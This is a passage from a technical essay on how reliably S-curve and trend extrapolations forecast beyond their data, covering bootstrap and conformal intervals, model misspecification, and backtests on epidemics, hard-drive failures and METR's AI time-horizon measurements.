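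A Bayesian prior, which assigns probabilities to parameter values before seeing the data, can have the same effect. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy points from the early half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Their prior made all ceilings between 0 and 2 equally likely. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. They conclude that knowing the growth rate helps. This is plausible, because a curve with the wrong ceiling can then no longer fit the data by changing its growth rate. However, the prior's average was also 1, so an average estimate near 1 is weak evidence that the data determined the ceiling. The test would have been more convincing with a prior centred elsewhere.

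*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2012) reports a case in which later data exposed the influence of the prior. The study modelled how a hormone binds to cells. Its prior limited each unknown parameter to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ and gave each factor of ten equal probability. For one rate constant, the best fit was about 0.016, but most of the posterior probability lay above 1. Values above 1 fitted less well, but the data hardly distinguished among them, and they spanned five factors of ten within the permitted range. After further experiments made the parameter identifiable, the probability was concentrated near 0.016. The first result had depended heavily on the permitted range, which Raue and colleagues had chosen only to make the calculation possible.

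### Checking with a profile likelihood

A profile likelihood shows directly which ceilings the data can rule out. The evaluator fixes L at one value, finds the best m and s for it, and records how well that curve fits. Repeating this for a grid of values gives the profile:

PL(L) = the maximum of the likelihood over m and s, with L held fixed

An approximate 95% confidence interval contains every L for which −2 ln(PL(L)/PL(L̂)) is below 3.84, where L̂ is the best-fitting ceiling. With normal noise of known size σ, this quantity is the increase in the sum of squared errors, divided by σ².

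Raue and colleagues distinguish three profile shapes. A completely flat profile means other parameters can fully compensate for any change in this one, so even perfect measurements of the same kind could not determine it. If the profile has a peak but levels off above the cut-off on one side, the data are too few or too noisy, and the interval has no limit on that side. A profile that falls quickly on both sides gives a finite interval.

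In the two-curve example with noise of 0.01, a ceiling of 2 would score about 0.0001 on noise-free data from the true curve if the window ended at t = 4, and 0.04 if it ended at t = 7. Even an infinite ceiling would score only 0.13 with the window ending at t = 7, so the interval has a lower limit but no upper limit. If the window ended at t = 10, a ceiling of 2 would score 5.2 and fall outside the interval. For the four battery curves, where the noise level is unknown, the corresponding score is 6 × ln(0.0014/0.0011), or about 1.4, so the six points give no good reason to prefer any of the four.

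The profile also shows that the narrow interval is false. For the battery cut off at 80%, the evaluator can fix the drop at 1 Ah and let the other parameters adjust. A drop of that size centred on 4,000 cycles, with the width from the full fit, changes the curve before 1,270 cycles by about a millionth of an ampere-hour. The curve with this drop fits as well as the straight line, so the data put no upper limit on the drop. The evaluator can also profile the forecast by requiring the curve to pass through a chosen value at 2,000 cycles. The formula permits a sudden drop at 1,900 cycles, so very low capacities at that point are also compatible with the data.

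The delta method is a poor substitute for this check because it uses only the slope of the curve at the best fit, so it can't detect that the profile levels off further away. *Uncertainty analysis for non-identifiable dynamical systems* (Fröhlich, Theis and Hasenauer, 2014) compared several methods on two biological models with parameters that no amount of such data could determine. Both the bootstrap and methods based on local curvature gave misleading results for those parameters. The profile's cut-off of 3.84 is no longer exact at boundaries, so the profile is safer as a test for missing information than as a source of precise limits.

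If the profile is flat, the evaluator needs data from later in the curve. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) considers logistic growth experiments in which the researcher can temporarily change the ceiling. Changing it early left the parameters non-identifiable, because the ceiling has little influence at that stage, and changing it later was more informative. An agent's owner can fix the floor at several values, such as 0%, 0.5% and 1%, refit the rest of the curve to the two weeks of data for each value, and extend the test if all the fits are about equally good.

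A profile that closes on both sides still depends on the chosen formula. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of sigmoids that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half of their ceiling. Even unlimited noise-free data from before that point could not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5. Yet a logistic curve fitted to noisy data from this family might produce a finite interval. They call the result of such a fit "spurious certainty". In one of their simulations, a disease spreads through two groups, with 10% and 90% of the population. Two settings for the groups' immunity and incubation periods gave the same case counts for 18 days and very different ones afterwards.

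## When does a 95% interval hold 95% of the time beyond the window?

A nominal 95% interval for a point beyond the evaluation window has 95% coverage if all of these conditions hold:

- The true curve belongs to the family that the evaluator fits.
- The noise model is correct, including any dependence between errors.
- The data identify every parameter that affects the forecast, which a short window often fails to do for the ceiling.
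- There are enough data for the bootstrap's approximations to be accurate.
- The process that generated the data continues unchanged until the deployment horizon.

Data from the window can reveal a badly wrong noise model or a sample that is too small. They can reveal a wrong curve only if it already fits badly inside the window, and they contain no information about changes that happen after it.

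### Dependent errors and drift

A wrong noise model lowers coverage even if the forecast is right on average. In the agent example, with 100 requests a day, a correlation of 0.01 between requests on the same day doubled the variance of the estimated failure rate. A 95% confidence interval that ignores the correlation contains the true rate about 83% of the time. At 400 requests a day, the same correlation would multiply the variance by five and lower coverage to 62%.

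King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, found a more extreme case. They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three noise levels, then fitted an epidemic model to the running total of cases to estimate the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. The estimates were about right on average, but nominal 99% intervals contained the true number only about 25% of the time. Each running total includes all the earlier errors, so successive errors are not independent, and the totals look much smoother than the weekly counts. An evaluator who fits a sigmoid to an agent's cumulative failures makes the same mistake. Intervals based on weekly or daily counts can also be too narrow. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the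 effective reproductive number* shows that this happens when counts vary more than the assumed Poisson distribution allows.

The future can also depart from the past without any identifiable event. Suppose the agent's underlying failure rate moves up or down at random by about 0.02 percentage points a day. Over two weeks it typically moves by less than 0.1 points, too little to detect against a daily scatter of 1.4 points. By day 365 the total change has a standard deviation of 0.37 points, as large as the standard error of the owner's two-week estimate. The owner's 95% interval would then contain that day's rate about 83% of the time. King and colleagues recommend models that include randomness in the process itself, because the uncertainty in those models' forecasts grows with the horizon.

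### What the theorems guarantee

Most theorems about bootstrap intervals are asymptotic. They show that if the model is right, coverage approaches 95% as the number of measurements grows while the curve family and the horizon stay fixed. *Transform-Resampled Double Bootstrap Percentile with Applications in System Reliability Assessment* (Gong, He and Li, 2025) proves that the coverage error of two simple bootstrap methods for a lower reliability limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the error. An evaluator can't tell from this rate how large the error is with 14 days of data.

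The theorems usually concern coverage averaged over possible data sets, but an evaluator has only one data set. Zhang and Politis study conditional coverage, the probability that the interval computed from the data in hand contains the new measurement. They prove that in linear regression, the conditional coverage of an interval built from resampled residuals has about a 50% chance of being below the stated level, even in large samples. Conditional coverage does get closer to the stated level as the sample grows.

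In Zhang and Politis's simulations with 100 measurements, only 24% of the data sets gave a conditional coverage of at least 95%, and a quarter gave 91.0% or less. With 1,600 measurements, 43% gave at least 95%, and a quarter gave 94.3% or less. Computing the residuals by leaving out each measurement in turn raised the share with at least 95% coverage from 24% to 81% with 100 measurements. Zhang and Politis also developed a bootstrap that lets the evaluator choose the probability of avoiding undercoverage, though its intervals are slightly wider.

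Conditional coverage varies much more when parameter error is large relative to noise. In the battery example, the parameter error at 2,000 cycles was 0.75 times the noise. The 95% prediction interval there has a conditional coverage of 98.6% if the fitted capacity is exactly right, and 83% if it is off by two standard errors. If the parameter error were 20 times the noise, as it might be far beyond the data, about 95% of evaluators would have an interval that contained nearly every future measurement at that point, and about 5% would have one that contained almost none.

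### What a wrong curve does to coverage

Now suppose that the curve family is wrong, so that forecasts miss the true value by b standard errors on average. If the forecasts are roughly normally distributed, a nominal 95% confidence interval has this coverage:

coverage = Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. More data in the same window reduce the standard error but leave the bias unchanged, so b increases. For example, the agent's owner might assume a constant failure rate when the true rate rises from 2% during the test to 2.37% by day 365. The table shows the coverage of the owner's interval for the later rate, with independent requests.

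| Requests per day in the two-week test | Standard error (percentage points) | Bias in standard errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 | 83% |
| 400 | 0.19 | 2 | 48% |
| 900 | 0.12 | 3 | 15% |

Prediction intervals lose less coverage when random scatter is large relative to the bias. At the higher rate, the owner's interval of 0 to 5 failures for a day of 100 requests would still contain the number of failures on about 97% of days. A good record on daily predictions is therefore weak evidence that the estimated long-run rate is correct.

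In an example from O'Hagan's *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016), an analyst fits a straight line through the origin to the output of a machine that turns effort x into work. The true output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which bends because friction wastes a larger share of the effort as x grows. With data from x = 0.1 to x = 4, the estimated slope approaches 0.565 as the sample grows, although the true slope at the origin is 0.65. O'Hagan's standard errors for the slope (0.029, 0.017 and 0.012 for the three sample sizes below) imply the following coverage for a 95% confidence interval for the machine's output.

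| Forecast point | Average error of the line | 11 measurements | 31 measurements | 91 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4 (end of the window) | 0.09 | 87% | 72% | 51% |
| x = 6 | 0.39 | 39% | 3% | under 1% |
| x = 8 | 0.81 | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

This would be hard to detect from the data. The standard errors imply noise of about 0.25 per measurement, so even with 91 measurements, a test designed for this kind of bend would detect it only about 40% of the time.

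A longer window can reduce the error and still make coverage worse. In O'Hagan's other example, an object in a hot medium heats up and then cools, with a true peak temperature of 12.17 at time 2.24. The fitted formula uses the wrong kind of cooling. Fitting it to 91 observations up to time 1 gives a peak of 19.42 with a standard error of 1.55, while fitting it to 91 observations up to time 2 gives 14.75 with a standard error of 0.38. The longer window removed almost two-thirds of the error, but the standard error shrank even more, so the error rose from 4.7 to 6.8 standard errors.

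### Why the error grows with distance

A least-squares fit balances overestimates against underestimates inside the window, but beyond it there are no measurements to keep the curve close to the truth. Suppose an evaluator fits a straight line to evenly spaced measurements of a slightly bent quadratic curve. One window length past the end of the data, the bias is 13 times as large as at the end, while the standard error is only 2.6 times as large. A bias of 0.4 standard errors at the end of the window, which reduces coverage only to 93%, therefore grows to about 2 standard errors, which reduces coverage to 50%.

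The last few measurements affect the forecast especially strongly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works this out for scaling laws, the curves that AI developers use to predict a large model's loss, or prediction error, from smaller training runs. A simple power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and errors at the ends of the fitted range distort its forecasts most. With five evenly spaced points and a forecast one window length past the end, an error in the last measurement shifts the forecast by 1.4 times the error's size. An error in the middle measurement shifts it by only 0.2 times the error's size, no matter how far ahead the forecast is.

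For a sigmoid, the bias stops growing once the true and fitted curves have both flattened. The bias then equals the difference between their floors, which may still be large.

An interval that widens with distance is not guaranteed to hold 95% of the time beyond the window. The forecast band in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) widens beyond the pilot runs, but only because of parameter error. The calculation takes both the power law and its floor as given.

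Even within one family of curves, fits that are almost equally good can give very different forecasts. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) reports two scaling curves whose fitting losses on simulated data were both within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the range of the data, the two curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the computing power needed to reach the same model loss. On four published data sets, curves that fitted at least as well as the result of a standard search differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arose because the search results were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible fit. The paper's algorithm finds the range of forecasts from all curves within a chosen tolerance of the best fit. A 1% tolerance is not a confidence level, so this range has no stated coverage, but a wide range shows that the forecast depends on which good fit is chosen.

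### Coverage in simulation studies

The bootstrap can perform well when the fitted family contains the true model. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials*, Ratti, Perlino and colleagues (2026) forecast how many more patients in a clinical trial would have an event such as a relapse. For each scenario they simulated 1,000 trials of 1,000 patients and computed 95% prediction intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples. With the correct model, coverage was at least 95% in every scenario, though it was slightly lower at longer horizons. Intervals that treated the fitted parameters as exact always had lower coverage. At long horizons their coverage stayed well below 95%, even when patients had been observed for longer before the forecast.

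Ratti and colleagues then fitted more flexible models to data from a Weibull distribution, and coverage stayed close to 95%. This is a limited test of robustness, because one of these models includes the Weibull as a special case and the others can approximate it closely. The experiment mainly shows that extra flexibility reduced coverage very little with 1,000 patients.

An approximate curve can give a biased estimate even inside the window. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, simulated an epidemic that peaked in week 13 and fitted an exponential curve to the weekly cases, using windows that started in week 1 and ended between weeks 3 and 13. Among the longer windows, the estimated growth rate fell as the window grew, because an epidemic slows as fewer people remain susceptible. A longer window reduces random error but risks moving the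 estimate too far from the true initial rate, and Ma knows of no reliable method for choosing the window. This kind of bias lowers coverage, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

Simulations of degradation have covered much shorter horizons than the agent's owner needs. *Degradation modeling applied to residual lifetime prediction using functional data analysis* (2011) checked the coverage of intervals for remaining life after 50% to 90% of the lifetime had passed. The full lifetime was therefore at most about twice the observed time, whereas the agent's horizon is 26 times its observed time.

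A planner may also need the whole future path to stay within limits. Meade and Islam (1995), in *Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts*, point out that this requires a prediction region instead of a single interval. If each of 12 monthly intervals has 95% coverage and misses are independent, all 12 hold only 54% of the time. Misses from one fitted curve tend to occur together, so the true figure would usually be higher, but still below 95%.

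### The double bootstrap

The double bootstrap corrects coverage errors that result from a small sample. The evaluator simulates data sets from the fitted curve, runs a complete bootstrap on each one, and counts how often the resulting nominal 95% intervals contain the fitted curve, which is the truth for the simulated data. If 91% do, the evaluator raises the nominal level until the simulated coverage reaches 95%, then uses that level for the real data.

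For reliability limits, adding a second stage of resampling reduces the coverage error from order 1/√n to order 1/n. But 1,000 simulated data sets with 1,000 resamples each require a million fits. Gong and colleagues avoid most of that computation by simulating the parameter estimates directly and reusing them in the second stage. This works for a class of lifetime distributions that includes the Weibull and lognormal. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) also aims for more accurate coverage with little computation. In its experiments with small and moderate samples, coverage was closer to 95% than with the benchmark methods, although the intervals were wider when there were very few resamples.

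The double bootstrap does not correct for a wrong curve. For O'Hagan's machine, every simulated data set would come from a straight line, so the simulated intervals would have about 95% coverage. The evaluator would then make almost no correction, and with 31 measurements the real coverage at x = 6 would remain about 3%. The double bootstrap tests whether the sample is large enough if the model is right, and the evaluator has to establish that the model is right in some other way.

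### Averaging over several curves

An evaluator who is unsure which curve to use can fit several families of curves and combine their forecasts, giving more weight to those the data support. The combined interval includes the disagreement between families, so it is usually wider than an interval from one of them. This corrects the overconfidence that comes from choosing a single curve.

For O'Hagan's machine, the candidates could be the straight line and the true bent curve. A common weighting uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Even with 91 measurements, the line would get slightly more than half the weight in a typical sample. The average would still be a large improvement, because its interval at x = 6 would include most of the bent curve's forecasts.

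That success depends on having the true curve among the candidates. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* describes weighted averaging as sensible when one of the models is true but nobody knows which. If all the candidates level off too early, their average does too. With more data, the weights tend to concentrate on the family that best describes the window, regardless of how well that family predicts what comes after it.

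Ratti and colleagues' data from a childhood leukaemia trial show that a model can rank well on BIC and still forecast badly. The lognormal model had the third-best BIC of 13 models at the interim analysis, yet the later number of events fell outside its interval and inside the intervals of eight models that ranked below it. BIC weighting would have given the lognormal only about 11% of the weight, so averaging the models would probably have worked in this trial. But the interim data alone could not have shown that the models with most of the weight would also forecast well.

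### Model-discrepancy terms

Another approach is to admit that the curve is wrong and add an unknown function for its error:

measurement = f(x) + δ(x) + noise

The discrepancy δ(x) is often modeled as a Gaussian process, a random smooth function whose values at nearby points are similar. Including it keeps the estimated uncertainty from shrinking to zero around a biased answer as measurements accumulate when the curve is wrong.

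O'Hagan added such a discrepancy term to the machine example. Inside the window, at x = 1.5, predictions were good and improved with more data. At x = 6, the prediction was still acceptable, but extra measurements between 0 and 4 did not improve it, and predictions were worse at larger x. Far from the data, the measurements barely constrain a zero-mean Gaussian process for the discrepancy, so the forecast returns to the fitted line and the interval's extra width depends on the analyst's assumptions.

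The data also cannot separate the curve from its discrepancy, because for any slope of the line, some function δ makes the line plus δ match reality perfectly. O'Hagan suggests using prior knowledge, for example that friction causes no loss at x = 0 and larger losses as x increases. This knowledge must also be correct beyond the window, where there are no measurements to check it against.

A close fit inside the window does not show which discrepancy term to use. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* compared four descriptions of the error in a model of electrical currents in cells. Two that used Gaussian processes fitted the calibration data best, but one of them overfitted.

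### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors on data that the fit did not use. Suppose the evaluator holds out 19 observations and records the absolute error of each prediction. If a new observation is exchangeable with those 19, meaning that the order of the 20 carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the largest held-out error. This holds even if the curve is wrong, and for any noise distribution, because the held-out errors include the effects of both. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) emphasises that the guarantee is for average coverage, and that coverage at each particular x would require further assumptions.

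A forecast for day 365 violates exchangeability because that day is later than every observed day. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) adapt the method by testing the extrapolation on existing training runs. They sort the runs along the axis of interest, fit the curve to the lowest 40%, and record its errors on all the runs above the cut. They repeat this, raising the cut in steps of 5% until it passes 85%. The quantiles of the pooled errors give a 90% interval. If the curve was usually too high in these tests, the interval shifts downwards, unlike an ordinary bootstrap interval.

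The rehearsals can only test forecasts within the recorded data. With a 14-day record, the first cut would fall at about day 5.6, and the most distant rehearsed forecast would be for day 14, or 2.5 times the length of the fitted record. The owner needs a forecast at 26 times the length of the record. Bryant and Liu's method also pools errors from short and long gaps, so the interval has the same relative width at every distance. Consistently small errors in the rehearsals are therefore good evidence about forecasts for the third week, but little evidence about forecasts for the following year.

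*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) tested prediction intervals on real data sets by holding out increasingly remote observations. Standard methods, including conformal ones, had too little coverage as the extrapolation increased. The paper's own method became conservative instead, but its guarantee assumes, roughly, that the curve's derivatives outside the data stay within the range they had inside, which nobody can check. The battery in the earlier examples violates this assumption for the first derivative. When it reached 80% of its initial capacity, it was losing about 0.6 Ah per thousand cycles, its fastest loss so far. At the inflection point, fewer than 500 cycles later, it was losing about 1.5 Ah per thousand.

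## How have S-curve forecasts fared when later data arrived?

A backtest checks how similar forecasts did in the past, because the data needed to check a new extrapolation don't exist yet. The evaluator takes an old record, hides everything after a cut-off date, fits the curve to the rest, and computes an interval for a later date. The evaluator then checks whether the interval contains the hidden value for that date. Repeating this for several cut-offs and many units measures the method's coverage.

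A high score from a few forecasts is weak evidence that a method's intervals are reliable. A method whose 95% intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time will get all ten forecasts right in 11% of backtests with ten independent forecasts. Forecasts from neighbouring cut-offs also share most of their data, so they tend to miss together. A one-year record of an earlier agent would give the agent's owner only one test of a forecast from day 14 to day 365. Moving the cut-off to day 28 would give a second test, but that forecast would extend to 13 times the length of its data instead of 26, and it would be checked against the same outcome on day 365.

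Hindsight is harder to exclude, because an evaluator who chooses the curve after seeing the whole record has used the hidden data, even if the fitting software hasn't. Forecasts published before the outcome avoid this problem, but they are often isolated predictions without an interval, so an evaluator can measure only the size of their error.

### A predicted plateau in AI progress

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 9 February 2026) gives an S-curve forecast of METR's 50% time horizon over calendar time. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had reported that the horizon of the best models had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months.

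Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth had already been slowing for eight months. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

That comparison favours the sigmoid for reasons that have little to do with how well it forecasts. The sigmoid has three parameters to the exponential's two. It was also fitted by minimising errors in minutes, while the exponential was fitted by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In squared minutes, a 10% error on a horizon of 160 minutes counts 64 times as much as predicting 4 minutes instead of 2, so the last few models largely determine the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is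 unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They describe their aim as "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

Their results imply a ceiling of at most about 5.2 hours. With a mean squared error of 27 over 15 models, the curve can't be off by more than about 20 minutes for any model. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve was at most about 2 hours 37 minutes when GPT-5 came out, two months after the inflection point. A logistic curve is above half its ceiling after its inflection point, so the ceiling must be less than twice 2 hours 37 minutes.

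On 20 February, eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its record. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower limit is slightly above the highest plateau the fit allows. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

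Measurement error is unlikely to explain the mismatch between the fitted plateau and the later data. The comparison isn't exact, because METR enlarged its task suite after collecting the data that Ge and colleagues used. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error common to all tasks would also move the earlier horizons and therefore the plateau fitted to them.

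The sigmoid failed as we would expect from Sandberg and colleagues' simulations, with its inflection point close to the present and its ceiling not far above the latest data. Ge and colleagues gave no interval, so we can measure the error of their point forecast but not coverage.

They also fitted a second model, in which a horizon is the product of a base model's ability and a boost from training it to reason, each following its own sigmoid. The inflection points were November 2024 for the base models and June 2026 for reasoning. This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. The November measurements show no sign of flattening, but the two forecasts had begun to diverge only a few months earlier.

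### Four curves that fit the same record

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data up to December 2025 shows why the choice of curve was so open. It estimates a difficulty for each task and lets AI models' ability follow one of four paths over time, which are linear (meaning exponential growth in the horizon), quadratic, power-law and saturating. All four fitted about equally well. Their predictive scores differed by at most about 6 points on a log scale, and the mean squared error of their success probabilities was 0.067 in every case. But the saturating path almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three all reach it eventually.

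A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of these shapes would probably fit the earlier AI models badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the reanalysis added the older data, the scores moved closer together, to within about 3 points. The longer record also has a visible kink, which a single smooth curve fits poorly. The older data therefore didn't settle which shape was best, but they suggested that all four were too simple.

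These scores come from leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a curve predicts each result from all the others. Because the others include results from the same period, this mostly tests how well the curve fills gaps inside the window. A backtest would hold out every AI model released after a certain date. A saturating curve can do well on one check and fail the other, because it mainly predicts what happens after the last observation.

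### Epidemic curves

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many forecasters wanted to know when cases would peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied this question in *Predictability*, using an epidemic model in which people move into and out of confinement. In the model, growth slows over several weeks after a lockdown starts. If the lockdown is strict enough, cases then fall. Otherwise they keep growing exponentially, at a lower rate, until too few people remain to infect.

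The curve bends in both cases, so a bend is not evidence of an approaching peak. With the median parameter values from the fit to Spanish data, the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 to about 31 days, but growth doesn't stop. An evaluator who saw only the slowdown might well fit a sigmoid to it.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish cases up to 29 March 2020. The lower edge of the 95% band flattened, while the upper edge kept growing exponentially. The model gave a 26% probability that the existing lockdown would produce a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April, but one outcome with a 26% probability does not refute the forecast. Spain also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the restrictions behind the forecast changed one day after the data ended.

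Data from the peak helped only for a short time. A fit to data up to 18 April gave a narrower band, but actual cases departed from the most likely path about two weeks later. A fit to data up to 9 May gave a range of about three months, centred on the end of October, for the end of the epidemic, defined as fewer than 1,000 active cases. In July, Spain was still on a long plateau of new cases. Castro and colleagues show when the forecasts went wrong, but they don't count how often the later data fell within their intervals.

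Castro and colleagues also fitted the model to simulated case counts without noise, taken only from the growth phase. The possible paths still diverged widely, so better data would not have solved the problem. In both the real and the simulated data, adding more days did not always narrow the forecast. This is because exponential growth turns a small error in a parameter into a large error in the number of cases.

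### Fleets of machines

Fleet records contain enough forecasts to measure coverage. The share of a batch of machines that has failed by a given age can also follow an S-shaped curve, especially when most failures come from wear. The ceiling of this curve is known, unlike the plateau in AI progress, because every machine eventually fails if it stays in service.

Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, backtested failure forecasts for a cloud storage company's hard drives. The records cover 504,624 drives, 99 drive models and 31,881 failures. For each of nine successive years, Amer and Long fitted their models to the data up to the end of that year and forecast the next year's failures. They used the drives' actual running time in the forecast year, so the backtest evaluates forecasts of failure rates, not fleet size.

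For 169 combinations of drive model and year with plenty of data, nominal 95% intervals contained only 44% of the annual failure counts when the forecasts assumed no unusual years. Allowing for changes across the whole fleet, and for good and bad years of individual drive models, raised this to 92%. The narrow intervals treated failures as independent given each drive's model and age, but drives of the same model tend to have bad years together. This is the same error as ignoring the correlation between an agent's requests on the same day, but its effect was much larger here.

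Amer and Long also used these nine years while developing their models, so the 92% may be slightly too high. Their results also show that forecasts can get worse even when the statistical score improves. Giving each drive model its own wear-out pattern improved the score, but the median forecasts exceeded the total number of failures by 50% to 73%. With one pattern shared by all drive models, plus annual variation, the forecasts were 4% too low. A fixed lifetime curve used in many storage simulations predicted 2.4 times the observed failures.

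Nine good one-year forecasts are little evidence that forecasts of the distant future will be accurate. Only 2% of the recorded operating time came from drives older than eight years. Models with similar three-year forecasts differed by up to 18 percentage points in their estimates of the probability of surviving fifteen years. Different assumptions about future trends in the failure rate changed that probability by up to 27 points.

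In an earlier and much shorter test on the same company's drives, Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker (2020), in *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data*, fitted data up to March 2016 and forecast the failures in each of the next 26 weeks. For the two drive models they discuss in detail, the 95% intervals contained the observed counts. The company was retiring old drives during this period, and the number of drives of one model in service fell from over 4,000 to fewer than 500. Lewis-Beck and colleagues corrected for this by updating the number in service every week, which a forecaster with only the March data could not have done.

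Their forecasts of warranty returns did worse. They fitted data on 63,132 systems from 2011 to 2016 and predicted the monthly returns for 2017. In the largest of four groups, one model's 95% intervals contained 15 of 24 counts and another's contained 19. They should have contained about 23. The first model assumes that damage accumulates over a system's whole history, so seasonal effects tend to average out. In the second, the risk depends on the current month. The second model's intervals contained more counts even though they were narrower on average, so the first model's main fault was its assumption about seasons.

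The childhood leukaemia trial that Ratti and colleagues analysed is a smaller check. Each model made only one forecast from one cut-off, so the trial can't measure any model's coverage.

The successful fleet forecasts covered the next few months or year and were based on several years of records, which included many failures. They also allowed for bad years or tracked changes in the fleet, and none had to estimate an unseen ceiling. The agent's owner has two weeks of data, must forecast a year ahead, and has none of these advantages except the ability to count the agents still in service.

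### Should forecasters assume that trends continue?

Forecasters have predicted several plateaus too early, but some plateaus do arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two more examples of premature predictions. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off while the rates kept falling, and official forecasts repeatedly showed the growth of solar power slowing when it didn't. Both are errors in point forecasts, chosen for the essay because they were failures. The essay also describes the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then did plateau, at about 3,500 km/h.

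For a trend that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, which holds that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has lasted already. In its usual mathematical form, if the trend has lasted T years, then

P(it lasts at least y more years) = T / (T + y)

If the AI trend began in 2019, T is 7, and the rule gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend ends within two years. The rule's median forecast is another seven years, but its 95% interval runs from about two months to 273 years. These figures depend on when the trend began. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over its whole record, but 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. If the faster trend counts as a new trend that is three years old, its chance of ending within two years rises to 40%.

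Even if growth stays exponential, the forecast depends on the rate. Over two years, METR's slower rate multiplies the horizon by 13 and its faster rate by 48. ErnestScribbler found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, which is good evidence about the past rate but does not show that the rate will stay the same.

The original exponential missed the same measurement as the sigmoid. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes in early 2025. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon a year later would have been about 2.7 hours, well below the 5.3-hour lower limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. A doubling time of 130.8 days would have given 5.8 hours, just inside the interval, but that estimate of the doubling time used most of the intervening year's data.

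Attempts to adjust the trend have missed in both directions:

- ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes.
- In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a value between 15 and 40. By March, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed over 100 hours. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November falls inside the January range. However, their new tasks are harder than the old ones, so neither forecast can be scored cleanly.
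- *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put growth at about ten times a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still ten times a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

A trend can also continue on a benchmark without continuing elsewhere. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with figures from OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of this gap could arise because real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which would shorten the horizons without slowing their growth. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, though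 this comparison covers only a few months at one company.

The failure of one sigmoid does not show that growth is exponential either. Claude Opus 4.6's result ruled out a curve with a ceiling of about 5 hours, but a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would be only 1.2% below the matching exponential at a horizon of 12 hours. The confidence interval for that measurement spans a factor of 12, so the measurement can't distinguish the two curves.

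Growth can also continue past one technology's plateau when another technology takes over. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points first grows exponentially. Its growth rate then falls by one step each time a component passes its inflection point, and the product levels off after the last one. A forecaster who expected the whole curve to flatten with the first component would be wrong, but growth would still end eventually. The airspeed record followed roughly this pattern as jets replaced propellers.

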